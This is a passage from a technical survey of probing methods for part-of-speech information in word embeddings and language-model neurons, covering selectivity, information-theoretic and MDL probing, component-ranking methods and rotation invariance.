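| Components (k) | 0.2√k | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
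| 1 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 42 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.98 |

This is as distributed as an embedding can be, at least on these axes. Any 42 components reach 90% and no set of 41 does, so here the curve gives the exact value of s. But we know that only because of how the example is set up. A real curve of the same shape could come from an embedding in which a better choice of ten components would reach 90%.

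No particular component is necessary either, since removing any one of the hundred lowers the accuracy by about 0.05 of a percentage point. All the information that separates nouns from verbs lies along one direction, the sum of the components. That sum divided by ten averages +2 for nouns and −2 for verbs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, so a classifier that uses only this number reaches an accuracy of 0.98. If the axes were rotated to make this direction the first component, the accuracy curve would start at 0.98 and stay there instead of climbing slowly.

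With 1,000 words, each component of this embedding would have an F-value of about 41 on average. A component with no part-of-speech information would practically never reach that value, yet each one alone classifies only 58% of words correctly. The order of the hundred components by F-value would be luck, so the forward, random and reversed rankings would give practically the same accuracy curve on new words.

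Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found something similar in trained image classifiers in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. In one network, a linear probe on a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on all of them, on a task with ten classes. Different random picks gave nearly the same result. For a task with 102 classes, the same network needed 80% of its neurons to keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy. Many different sets of neurons can therefore each be enough, and how large they must be depends on the task as much as on the network. In the ten-class task, a few hundred neurons were enough even though no single neuron mattered much. The percentages don't carry over from image models to words, but this ambiguity does.

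### Is the probe just memorising words?

Even with held-out data and baselines, a probe may be accurate partly because it has memorized words. It can learn that the vector of "walk" goes with the tag "verb", as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) puts it, without relying on anything grammatical in the vector. If "walk" also occurs in the test text, the probe can tag it correctly from memory.

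Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a measure called selectivity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assign every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in proportion to how common the real tags are, and relabel the whole corpus with these tags. If "love" gets the preposition tag, it is labelled a preposition in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

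They tested it on ELMo, a 2018 language model that produces contextual embeddings, using the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English newspaper text. They compared a linear probe with one that has a hidden layer, which can also learn nonlinear rules.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
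| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes look equally good on the real tags. The large one can learn nearly any labelling of words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% on nonsense labels. Limiting it to ten directions lowers its accuracy on the real tags by 0.2 points. Like the accuracy curve, this result gives an upper bound on the number of directions needed. Ten directions in the 1,024-dimensional space are enough for almost all of that accuracy, and fewer might be.

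Selectivity can also reverse a comparison. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe exploits it. Similarly, a curve of control accuracy against k would show how much of an ordinary curve's rise could come from memorising. When Antverg and Belinkov measured selectivity at increasing k, the linear probe was the more selective of their two probes beyond a certain number of neurons, whichever ranking they used.

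For static vectors, a simpler safeguard is to put each word in either the training set or the test set, but not both. A probe can't predict random labels for words it hasn't seen, so control accuracy falls to chance, and above-chance accuracy on the real tags can't come from memorising each word's tag. The split also matters for contextual vectors, because the same word appears in both training and test sentences with slightly different vectors. The linear probe's 71.2% control accuracy shows how easily a probe recognises such words.

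Testing a probe on held-out words removes most memorisation but not all of it. "Walks" and "walked" share a fragment in fastText, so a probe that has memorised the label of one may apply it to the other. Closed classes are also a problem because they have too few words to split. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues dropped every grammatical value with fewer than 100 distinct words in any of their three portions, which mostly removed distinctions that only function words make.

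Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* because the ideal solver is a pure memoriser with no trained weights, which looks up the label of a known word and otherwise guesses the most common label. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at remembering words, although people's knowledge of a language includes a great deal of memorised vocabulary. The random labels also remove ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task.

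*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that puts the tagging task to a language model through a prompt. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, though other tests in the paper suggested it was the most selective. The score on random tags depends on both the probe and the representation, because memorising the tags requires a probe that can store labels and also vectors that make words easy to tell apart. The standard reading attributes success on random tags to the probe alone, but the paper argues that the probe should then succeed on them with any representation.

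### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues raise a deeper objection about what probes are supposed to measure. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between a word's tag T and its vector R, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R). The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before one sees anything, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after one sees the vector. In their English data, H(T) is 3.61 bits, compared with 4 bits for sixteen equally common tags.

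Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe gives an upper bound on it. If p is the probability the probe assigns to the correct tag, the average of −log₂ p over many unseen words cannot be smaller than H(T | R). A BERT probe that averages 0.23 bits in English therefore shows that the vectors hold at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits about the tag. A better probe can only tighten the bound, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex.

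They then apply the data-processing inequality, the theorem that no computation on data can add information about anything else. BERT computes its vectors from a sentence, so the vectors cannot hold more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from them, so they cannot hold less. The two amounts are then equal whatever BERT has learned, and the same would be true of an untrained network.

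The argument is even stronger for static vectors. A static vector is a function of the word, so if no two words share a vector, it holds exactly as much information about the tag as the word's identity does. This is as true of random vectors as of word2vec. It is also true of a single component: if no two words have exactly the same value on component 1, that value identifies the word and so holds the same information about the tag. With an unlimited probe and unlimited data, every accuracy curve would therefore reach its ceiling at k = 1. Whether part of speech is concentrated or distributed is thus not a meaningful question in terms of mutual information, and can only be a question about how easily a limited probe extracts the tag.

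The estimates in the same paper show the difference. A one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else, encodes only the word's identity. By the theorem, it and fastText contain the same information, except in the occasional case where two words share a vector. But the uncertainty about part of speech left after training the best probe was 0.64 bits for one-hot vectors and 0.39 for fastText in English, and 0.80 and 0.19 in Finnish. The gap presumably arises because a probe can apply what it learns from one fastText vector to similar ones, which helps most in a language like Finnish, where words have many forms. In six of the eleven languages, BERT came out slightly worse than fastText, which is impossible for the true quantities. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data. They conclude that the field needs a definition of ease of extraction,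 which they leave to others.

*Before the Choice* (2026) accepts the inequality but denies that it matters. It studies how a network represents and organises information that the input already contains, so it defines what it measures partly by comparison with what one can reconstruct from the input. An accuracy curve describes organisation in this sense.

### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers one definition of ease. Alice has a list of vectors with their tags, Bob has only the vectors, and ease is measured by the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to know every tag. Without a model, each tag takes log₂ 45 = 5.5 bits because there are 45 possible tags, which comes to more than 5,000 kilobits for the 950,000 words of the paper's training text. If Alice and Bob share a probe, a tag takes −log₂ p bits, where p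 is the probability the probe gives that tag. That is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9, and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, and getting it to him also takes bits.

In the online version, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without a model. Both then train the same probe on those words, and Alice uses it to encode the tags up to 0.2%. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the share sent each time, until the whole list has arrived. If the tags follow a simple rule in the vectors, the probe learns it early and the remaining tags take few bits to send. If the probe must learn every word separately, training on the early blocks helps little with the later ones. A second version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and uses fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise.

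On ELMo's first contextual layer, a probe with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on the real tags and 91.9% on random ones, a modest gap. The variational code was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the layer below, where vectors don't yet depend on context, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), so selectivity was negative, but their code was longer (267 kilobits against 163). The online code gave the same ordering. Accuracy also varied with the probe's settings, while the code lengths agreed across all ten settings that Voita and Titov tried.

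The variational code also shrinks the probe as it trains. On the lower layer, the probe's two hidden layers each started with 1,000 units. They kept 33 and 49 units with real tags, and 214 and 137 with random tags. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) has since applied the online code to sounds. It divides the code length without a model by the online code length, so that results from datasets of different sizes can be compared.

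A curve of code length against k would suit the ranking of components better than a curve of training accuracy. A component that carries no part-of-speech information still gives the probe another weight to learn, so adding it should lengthen the code or leave it unchanged. The curve's lowest point would therefore mark a sensible number of components for a given ranking and probe, though that number would still be an upper bound on s. Code lengths in kilobits are also hard to interpret at first, because they depend on the amount of text and on the training procedure that Alice and Bob agree on.

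The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises a 2020 result by Zhu and Rudzicz, who split a probe's average loss into the entropy of the labels, minus the mutual information, plus the probe's own error. They showed that selectivity, measured with this loss instead of accuracy, and the information gain that Pimentel and colleagues compute have closely related errors. They also showed that the two measures are equivalent under idealised assumptions about the random labels.

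### Usable information, floors and ceilings

Another definition of ease dates from 2020, and Pimentel and colleagues mention it as a possible exception to the lack of a definition. Usable information, or V-information, is mutual information for an observer who can use only a fixed family V of predictors. It is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves without the vector, minus the lowest average loss that any of them achieves with it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of encryption, which removes a text's usable information for a reader without the key. Decrypting the text restores that information, although mutual information doesn't change at either step. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) notes that scrambling a vector reversibly also destroys usable information and leaves mutual information unchanged. When V contains every possible function, usable information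 equals mutual information.

The accuracy curve shows how much part-of-speech information is usable, measured in accuracy, by linear probes that see only k given components, as k grows. The result depends on the vectors, their axes and the family of probes, so two families can give different answers that are both correct. In the example of the hundred weak components, a probe limited to one component recovers almost nothing, while a probe that can use any single direction recovers everything.

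The most recent proposals concern how to scale probe scores. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between a floor, which is the score that simple, declared inputs already achieve, and a ceiling, which is the best possible score from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the useful figure is the share of it that the probe recovers. In the example with a hundred components, the floor is 0.50 and the ceiling 0.98, so ten components at 0.74 recover half of the headroom. In one of Garg's experiments, a probe on a small transformer recovered 78% of the headroom before the data changed and 82% after. Its score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which alone would have suggested a damaged representation, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Köhn's two baselines from 2015 were a similar floor and ceiling.

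Garg also retested four well-known claims about what language models represent against a floor computed from the text alone. Some survived, but the text itself largely explained others. Choosing the floor is the hard part. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) lists superficial cues from the context among the known reasons for high probe scores. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, requires two controls: random labels, and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns its random labels by position in a chain of reasoning instead of by word, because its probes could exploit position.

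Spelling is the main surface feature that could confound tests for part of speech in static vectors. A classifier that sees only the last three letters of an English word will get many adverbs and participles right, and fastText builds its vectors partly from such letter sequences. A fastText curve that beats the majority-class baseline but not the spelling classifier would show only that the vectors retain information about word endings.

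## Do other ways of ranking components give the same answer?

Different ranking methods partly agree. Kutuzov and colleagues ranked components by F-value, which measures how well each one separates the parts of speech by itself. Other researchers have used class averages, mutual information, the weights of a trained probe, or a search for sets of components that work well together. The resulting lists share many more components than they would by chance, but they differ enough to change the accuracy curve, especially at small k.

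### Scoring one component at a time

The quickest ranking uses no probe at all, and Antverg and Belinkov, who introduced it, call it Probeless. It averages the vectors of all the words with tag z to get a vector q(z), and does the same for every other tag. The score of a component is then

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of tags, and q(z) here means that component's value in the average vector. With two tags, r is just the gap between the two averages. Computing it takes one pass through the words and a sort.

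Probeless ignores how much values vary around the averages. Suppose nouns average 0 and verbs 1 on component A, with a standard deviation of 5, while on component B nouns average 0 and verbs 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Probeless ranks A higher, but the best cut-off classifies 54% of words correctly on A and 99% on B.

Dividing the gap by the standard deviation fixes this and gives Cohen's d, which *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) uses to pick the 500 neurons that best distinguish original prose from AI-written prose. For two classes, ranking components by d gives the same order as ranking them by F-value, because F = d² × n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) and the class sizes n₁ and n₂ are the same for every component. In the earlier example with noun values of 1, 2 and 3 and verb values of 5, 6 and 7, d is 4 and F is 16 × 9/6 = 24.

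Another score counts a component as on for a word when its value exceeds a threshold. To score a component for nouns, it divides the number of nouns for which the component is on by the number of words that are nouns, have the component on, or both. The score misses any component that marks nouns with an unusually low value. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares it with five other methods.

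Mutual information, applied to one component instead of the whole vector, can detect patterns that averages hide. The usual method sorts the component's values into bins and counts how often each bin x occurs with each tag y:

I = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Suppose a component is −3 for half the nouns, 3 for the other half, and 0 for all the verbs, with as many verbs as nouns. The F-value and Probeless both score it zero because the nouns and verbs have the same average. With three bins, its mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common tags, but a linear probe can use little of that information. The best single cut-off gets 75% of the words right, and logistic regression gives the component a weight of zero because the nouns lie symmetrically on either side of the verbs.

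Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) explain in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that mutual information is hard to estimate for continuous values, because the underlying probabilities are unknown. If the values are divided into bins, the estimate depends heavily on the number of bins. Ten bins and sixteen tags require 160 joint frequencies, and twenty conjunctions would average only two per bin. If every word has its own bin, each value identifies its word, and every component gets the same maximum score.

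Guyon and Elisseeff still defend scoring variables one at a time, because it takes only n scores and a sort for n variables and overfits less than a search through combinations. They add that ranking by a ratio much like the F-value is optimal for a standard linear classifier when the variables don't vary together within a class. The hundred weak components in the earlier example met that condition, but the components of real embeddings probably don't.

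### A pair that single scores miss

Suppose component 1 is +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, and component 2 is just that same noise. A cut-off at zero on component 1 classifies Φ(1/2) = 69% of the words correctly. Component 2 has the same distribution for nouns and verbs, so its mean difference and its mutual information with part of speech are both zero, and a cut-off on it does no better than guessing. But component 1 minus component 2 is +1 for every noun and −1 for every verb, so the two components together classify every word correctly.

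If the embedding also has fifty weakly informative components, every one-at-a-time ranking puts component 2 last. The accuracy curve then climbs slowly and reaches 100% only at the final step, although two components are enough. Even if the noise in the two components doesn't match perfectly and has a correlation of 0.9, the pair still reaches 87% accuracy. Word frequency was this kind of shared noise in the invented embedding of six words.

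Guyon and Elisseeff give a related example with two variables that each average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Either variable alone classifies 84% of cases correctly. Adding the two raises accuracy to 92% if their noise is independent, but doesn't help if their noise is identical. The variables' individual scores are the same in both cases, so individual scores can't be used to predict how much a second component will add.

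Sometimes no ranking gives the best set of k components for every k. If we add a component 3 that classifies 75% of the words correctly and has noise of its own, it becomes the best single component. But the best pair is components 1 and 2, which together reach 100%, while components 1 and 3 reach only 80%. A ranking that is best at k = 1 must start with component 3, so it can't be best at k = 2. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so practical methods mostly look for a good set instead.

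### Ranking by a probe's weights

A probe trained on the whole vector sees all the components together, so its weights can reflect combinations. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a logistic regression on the neurons of recurrent translation and language models by minimising

L(θ) = −Σ log P(correct tag) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where θ stands for the weights. The first term is the usual loss. The second, the lasso penalty, drives many weights to exactly zero. The third, the ridge penalty, keeps weights small and spreads them across similar components. The combination is called the elastic net.

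The lasso and ridge penalties treat duplicate components differently. If two identical components need a total weight of 1, the lasso penalty is the same whether one gets all of it or each gets half (|1| = |½| + |½|). The ridge penalty is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second, so it favours splitting the weight. With ten identical components, ridge gives each a tenth of the weight, and all ten may rank below a less informative component that has no copies. If the ten are only nearly identical, lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, so nine informative components can end up at the bottom of the ranking. Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net as a compromise.

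To turn weights into a ranking, they sort each tag's neurons by absolute weight and take the top ones that make up a small percentage of the tag's total weight. They pool these neurons across tags, then keep raising the percentage and adding the newly included neurons to the list until it covers them all. Antverg and Belinkov noticed that this gives every tag an equal share of the top places. If one tag has ten important neurons and another has two, the first ten places go to five from each tag, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. To avoid this, they rank neurons by average absolute weight across tags.

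The penalties also have to be set. On English part-of-speech tags, the probe's accuracy was 94.0% without penalties and 93.4% with both penalties at 0.00001, the setting Dalvi and colleagues chose. Raising the lasso penalty alone to 0.001 lowered accuracy to 82.8%. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) found setting the penalties by hand cumbersome and error-prone, and automated it. Their search favors penalties that give a large accuracy gap between the top and bottom 20% of neurons and a small loss in accuracy. Because the penalties are chosen partly to widen this gap, the gap is a poor test of the resulting ranking. Durrani and colleagues then retrain the probe on the top 1% of neurons, the top 2% and so on, until its accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the full probe's.

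Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that weight rankings are fragile because they depend on the penalties, on correlations between components and on each component's variance. If a component's values were ten times as large, an unpenalised probe would make the same predictions with a tenth of the weight on that component, and the component would drop in the ranking.

Ranking components by weight does find the pair in the example above, because the probe gives components 1 and 2 large weights of equal size and opposite sign. This ranking is correct if the aim is a small set of components that together predict part of speech well. But a high rank doesn't show that component 2 encodes part of speech, since the probe uses it only to cancel noise. The same problem arises in predicting cognitive ability from brain scans, where *Integrating across neuroimaging modalities boosts prediction accuracy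 of cognitive ability* warns that features with large weights may have no direct relation to the outcome.

How good a weight ranking looks also depends on the test. The probe tagged English with 93.5% accuracy when it used all 2,000 of the translation model's neurons. Dalvi and colleagues first set all but the top or bottom 200 to zero without retraining the probe, then retrained it on the same 200.

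| Neurons kept | Accuracy, same probe | Accuracy, retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Top 200 | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 200 | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The first test nearly guarantees a large gap, since the bottom neurons are the ones with tiny weights in this probe. After retraining, the gap shrinks from 54 points to 8.5. The ranking is still better than its reverse, but the bottom 200 neurons contain most of the information needed to predict part of speech with a new probe.

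The method is still used. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) picks neurons with a lasso probe and compares them with randomly chosen ones.

### Adding components one by one

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues rank components by how much each one improves a probe that already has the earlier ones. To make this greedy search affordable, they assume that, within each class v, the vectors h follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with average μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v, which records how much each component varies and how each pair varies together. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class:

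p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σ p(h | v′) p(v′)

where the sum runs over all the classes v′.

A normal distribution over 768 components determines the normal distribution over any subset of them. The probe for components 5, 90 and 301, for example, uses only those three entries of each average and the matching rows and columns of each covariance matrix. One round of training is therefore enough to score any set. The search tries each component alone and keeps the one that gives held-out words the highest log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of their correct labels. It then tries every pair that includes that component, and continues adding one component at a time up to 50.

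This method can find the pair in the example because the covariance matrix captures the noise that components 1 and 2 share. Once it has picked component 1, component 2 adds more than any other component. But a greedy search never removes a component it has picked. If component 3 is available, the search picks it first, then component 1, then component 2, and so uses three components where two would do.

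With all 768 components, the probe must estimate 768 averages and 295,296 variances and covariances for each class, far more than it can learn reliably for a class with a few hundred words. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore add a prior, an assumption about plausible values that keeps the estimates stable.

They also concede that real embeddings are unlikely to be normally distributed. They found two fastText components that clearly carry information about grammatical number in Portuguese but together don't follow a normal distribution. Their search had missed this pair, and they found it only with a different model of the data. The probe's boundaries can curve, though, so it could use the component on which nouns are at −3 or 3 and verbs at 0, because the nouns would have a much wider distribution than the verbs.

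### Searching for very small sets

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* adds two methods for linear probes. The first, adaptive thresholding, trains an elastic-net probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest absolute weights, retrains on them, and repeats with fewer each time. Ten copies of a neuron may each start with a small weight, but when the procedure drops some of them, retraining increases the weights of the others, so one should remain at the end.

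The second method is the provably optimal search mentioned earlier. It trains a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, with at most k non-zero weights, and rules out sets of neurons until it has proved that one set has the lowest loss. The guarantee applies only to the training data and to one penalty strength, which often has to be fairly high for the search to finish, so the chosen set may not score best on new data.

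The paper compares several methods on more than 100 yes-or-no labels, including sixteen for parts of speech, in seven language models. The scores are F1 on held-out data at the best layer for each label, averaged over labels and models.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
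| F-value | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Lasso weights | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The F-value and the plain mean difference perform almost equally well, while mutual information takes a hundred times as long and does slightly worse. Lasso weights are the worst way to choose a single neuron, probably because the largest weight in a big probe can belong to a neuron that is useful mainly in combination with others. By k = 8 neurons they are the best method, and beat the "optimal" search, which often hit its one-minute time limit.

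If skip-gram vectors behave similarly, a better ranking would have raised the first points of the 2016 accuracy curve only a little. But the comparison favours methods that score neurons one at a time, because every method chose from the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in a layer, and the optimal search chose from only the top 50. A neuron like component 2 would already have been excluded. The averages also cover labels as varied as programming languages and people's occupations, so the results for part of speech alone might differ.

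The paper recommends the mean difference for speed, adaptive thresholding for covering many values of k, and the optimal search for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### Combining several tests

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, combine three methods into one Embedding Dimension Importance (EDI) score. For each property, they use 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in that property, such as "The river flows swiftly" and "The river flowed swiftly" for tense. They represent each sentence by the average of its word vectors. The properties include negation, voice and definiteness but not part of speech.

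The first method is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For one component, it takes the difference between the two sentences of each pair, ranks the differences by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the component doesn't react to tense, positive and negative differences are mixed evenly and the sum comes to about half the total. A small p-value means that the sum is further from half than chance would explain. The second is mutual information with ten bins. The third trains a logistic regression repeatedly, dropping the least important components until 20 are left, and uses the absolute weights of those 20. After rescaling each result to run from 0 to 1,

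EDI = 0.6 × Wilcoxon + 0.2 × mutual information + 0.2 × weight

Karwa and Singh give the Wilcoxon test the most weight because it predicted importance well in their own testing, so the 0.6 is a judgement call. Tests of one component at a time make up 80% of the score, so component 2 in the example could never score more than 0.2.

The rescaling makes high scores hard to interpret. For pairs of synonymous sentences, the Wilcoxon test found no component with a meaningful difference, yet the top component had an EDI of 0.88, almost the same as the 0.89 for pairs like "easy" and "surprisingly easy", where the test did find one. This is probably because rescaling gives the best component a high value even when all the components are weak. A high score also doesn't show that a property is concentrated in a few components. One BERT component had the maximum EDI of 1.0 for definiteness, but a probe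 needed the top 25 components to reach 95% of its full accuracy on that property. For factuality (whether something is or could be so), it needed four.

Applying the score to part of speech would take some adjustment, since nouns and verbs don't come in natural pairs. One could write pairs of sentences that use a word such as "laugh" as a noun in one and a verb in the other, or replace the Wilcoxon test with one for unpaired groups.

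### How much the lists overlap

Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 components from three rankings: probe weights, the greedy Gaussian search and Probeless. Two random lists of 100 components out of 768 would share 13 on average, and three would share about 1.7. In all 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, the three lists shared more than random lists would. The largest overlap was usually between probe weights and Probeless, which are both meant to find components that separate the classes.

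They also compared the lists for the same attribute in different languages. With Probeless, the lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French had 70 components in common. The Gaussian lists rarely overlapped across languages, which Antverg and Belinkov count as a possible weakness. But the lists may differ only because some components are redundant. If several components carry the same information, Probeless ranks all of them highly, while the Gaussian method's greedy search picks one and skips the rest because they add nothing. Small differences in the data can then decide which one it picks.

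Fan and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on either. For part of speech in BERT, they compared each method's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons with those of the other methods. The average overlap was 0.27 for Probeless, 0.26 for elastic-net weights, 0.18 for ridge weights, 0.09 for the Gaussian search and 0.02 for random lists. Two equally long lists with an overlap of 0.27 share about 42% of their members. The paper's headline result is that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons, but this describes the methods that agree most.

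Fan and colleagues propose using such agreement as a measure of quality, since nobody knows which neurons truly matter and a neuron found by many methods is more likely to. This is sensible up to a point, but methods can also agree because they miss the same components. In the example, every method that scores components one at a time would rank component 2 low.

Testing each list with a probe has its own bias. When Fan and colleagues gave a linear probe without penalties the top 30 neurons from each ranking, ridge weights had the highest accuracy, 0.95, though they were only in the middle on agreement. Probeless reached 0.92 and random neurons 0.81. Ridge is itself a linear probe, so the test may favour it. The choice of ranking mattered less with 100 neurons, where ridge scored 0.98, Probeless 0.96 and random neurons 0.92.

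### Good probes with bad rankings

Antverg and Belinkov tested the seven rankings described earlier with both a linear and a Gaussian probe, to separate the quality of a ranking from the quality of a probe. Their accuracy curves go up to 150 components and cover nine languages, three layers of the model and thirteen attributes, including part of speech, tense and gender. They grouped the curves into three patterns.

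In the first pattern, which is the expected one, forward rankings score above the random order and reversed rankings score below it. In the second, the Gaussian probe has the highest accuracy even with a random or reversed order, once it has enough components. In the third, the linear probe has the highest accuracy with a random or reversed order, because the Gaussian probe's accuracy levels off early or falls as k grows, sometimes to below the majority-class baseline. The Gaussian probe fails this way when few or none of the informative components follow a normal distribution.

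Comparing only complete methods, each with its own probe and ranking, doesn't show which ranking is better, because the probes account for much of the difference between methods. In such a comparison, the Gaussian ranking would look better in the second pattern and worse in the third.

The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used few components, but its own ranking worked better when it used more. This fits how the Gaussian search works. Its first choice is the best of all 768 components, at least for a Gaussian probe, but each later choice depends on the earlier ones, so the list gets further from the best set as it grows. The search also tends to skip informative components that don't follow a normal distribution. Probeless usually did worse than both rankings, but it did best when the test was whether changing the components changes the model's output.

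Most of the part-of-speech combinations fit the second pattern, which Antverg and Belinkov attribute to the Gaussian probe memorising closed-class words such as "she" and "the". The Gaussian probe can memorise more than the linear probe because it has far more parameters. For each tag, with 50 components, it has 50 averages and 1,275 variances and covariances, while the linear probe has 50 weights and a bias.

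However, Antverg and Belinkov, like Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, required at least 100 distinct words per label, and few closed classes in English could have met that minimum. Memorising function words is therefore a more plausible explanation for the Gaussian probe's strong part-of-speech results in languages such as Finnish, where a single pronoun has many forms, than across languages in general.

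## Do the axes of an embedding mean anything, or only its directions?

The individual axes of a skip-gram embedding have no particular meaning. Infinitely many other sets of axes would give exactly the same predictions, and which set the model gets depends on its random starting values. The directions in the space stay the same whatever axes are used, and a handful of them can carry most of the part-of-speech information. Large language models are a mixed case, because something in their training slightly favours some axes over others.

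### Rotating every vector at once

Skip-gram uses its vectors only through the dot product of a word vector and a context vector. Rotating the whole space preserves lengths, angles and dot products, because a rotation matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, and therefore (Qw) · (Qc) = wᵀQᵀQc = w · c.

In the invented embedding of six words, the first two components of "bread" are 3 and 2, and those of the context vector for "the" are 1 and −1. Rotating these two axes by 45 degrees replaces x₁ and x₂ with (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. "Bread" becomes (0.71, 3.54), "the" becomes (1.41, 0), and their dot product is still 1. "Eat" becomes (−0.71, 3.54), and its dot product with "the" is still −1. But the new first component is 0.71 for every noun and −0.71 for every verb, so it classifies all six words correctly, while the best of the old components classified four correctly.

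Training doesn't favor any particular axes either. Each step moves a word vector by multiples of context vectors, and the size of each multiple depends only on dot products. If all the starting vectors were rotated, every later step would rotate with them, and training would produce the same embedding, rotated. When the starting numbers come from a normal distribution, a rotated start is exactly as probable as the original, so no orientation of the final embedding is more likely than another. The word2vec software draws its starting numbers from a uniform distribution, which isn't perfectly symmetric under rotation, but this probably favors the original axes only slightly.

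Besides rotating the space, one can stretch or skew it without changing the model's fit. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) notes that all the word vectors can be multiplied by any invertible matrix A, provided all the context vectors are multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. With 300 components, A has 300 × 300 = 90,000 free entries. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, make the same point about word2vec and GloVe, another widely used static embedding. They warn that stretching changes the cosine between two word vectors, on which most tests of embeddings rely, so one embedding may beat another partly because of which equally good solution the training happened to reach.

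This worry is smaller for skip-gram, because training from tiny starting values leaves little freedom beyond rotations. Each training step on a word w and a context c adds gc to w and gw to c, where g is a number. To first order, the sum of wwᵀ over all words and the sum of ccᵀ over all contexts both change by g(wcᵀ + cwᵀ). The two sums start near zero and so stay nearly equal, and the only matrices A that preserve this balance are rotations and reflections.

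*Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) compares two fastText skip-gram models trained on Russian Wikipedia. For each component, it lists the 50 words with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest, then measures how much these lists overlap between the two models. On the original axes, they overlap little. After each model's axes are rotated to align with its own principal components, the lists for the leading axes overlap far more. The two models learned much the same space, but with different axes.

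### What a rotation does to the accuracy curve

Rotating the embedding doesn't change the accuracy of a probe on the whole vector, because the probe's weights can rotate to match, but it does change the accuracy curve. In the example of a hundred weak components, turning the first axis to follow their sum lets that one component classify 98% of words correctly. The other 99 new axes are useless because they are at right angles to the sum, so nouns and verbs have the same average on each of them.

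A random rotation gives a result in between. It points the vector from the verb average to the noun average in a random direction, so the vector's components behave like draws from a normal distribution, with many near zero and a few large. The accuracies for random axes below are typical values calculated from this distribution.

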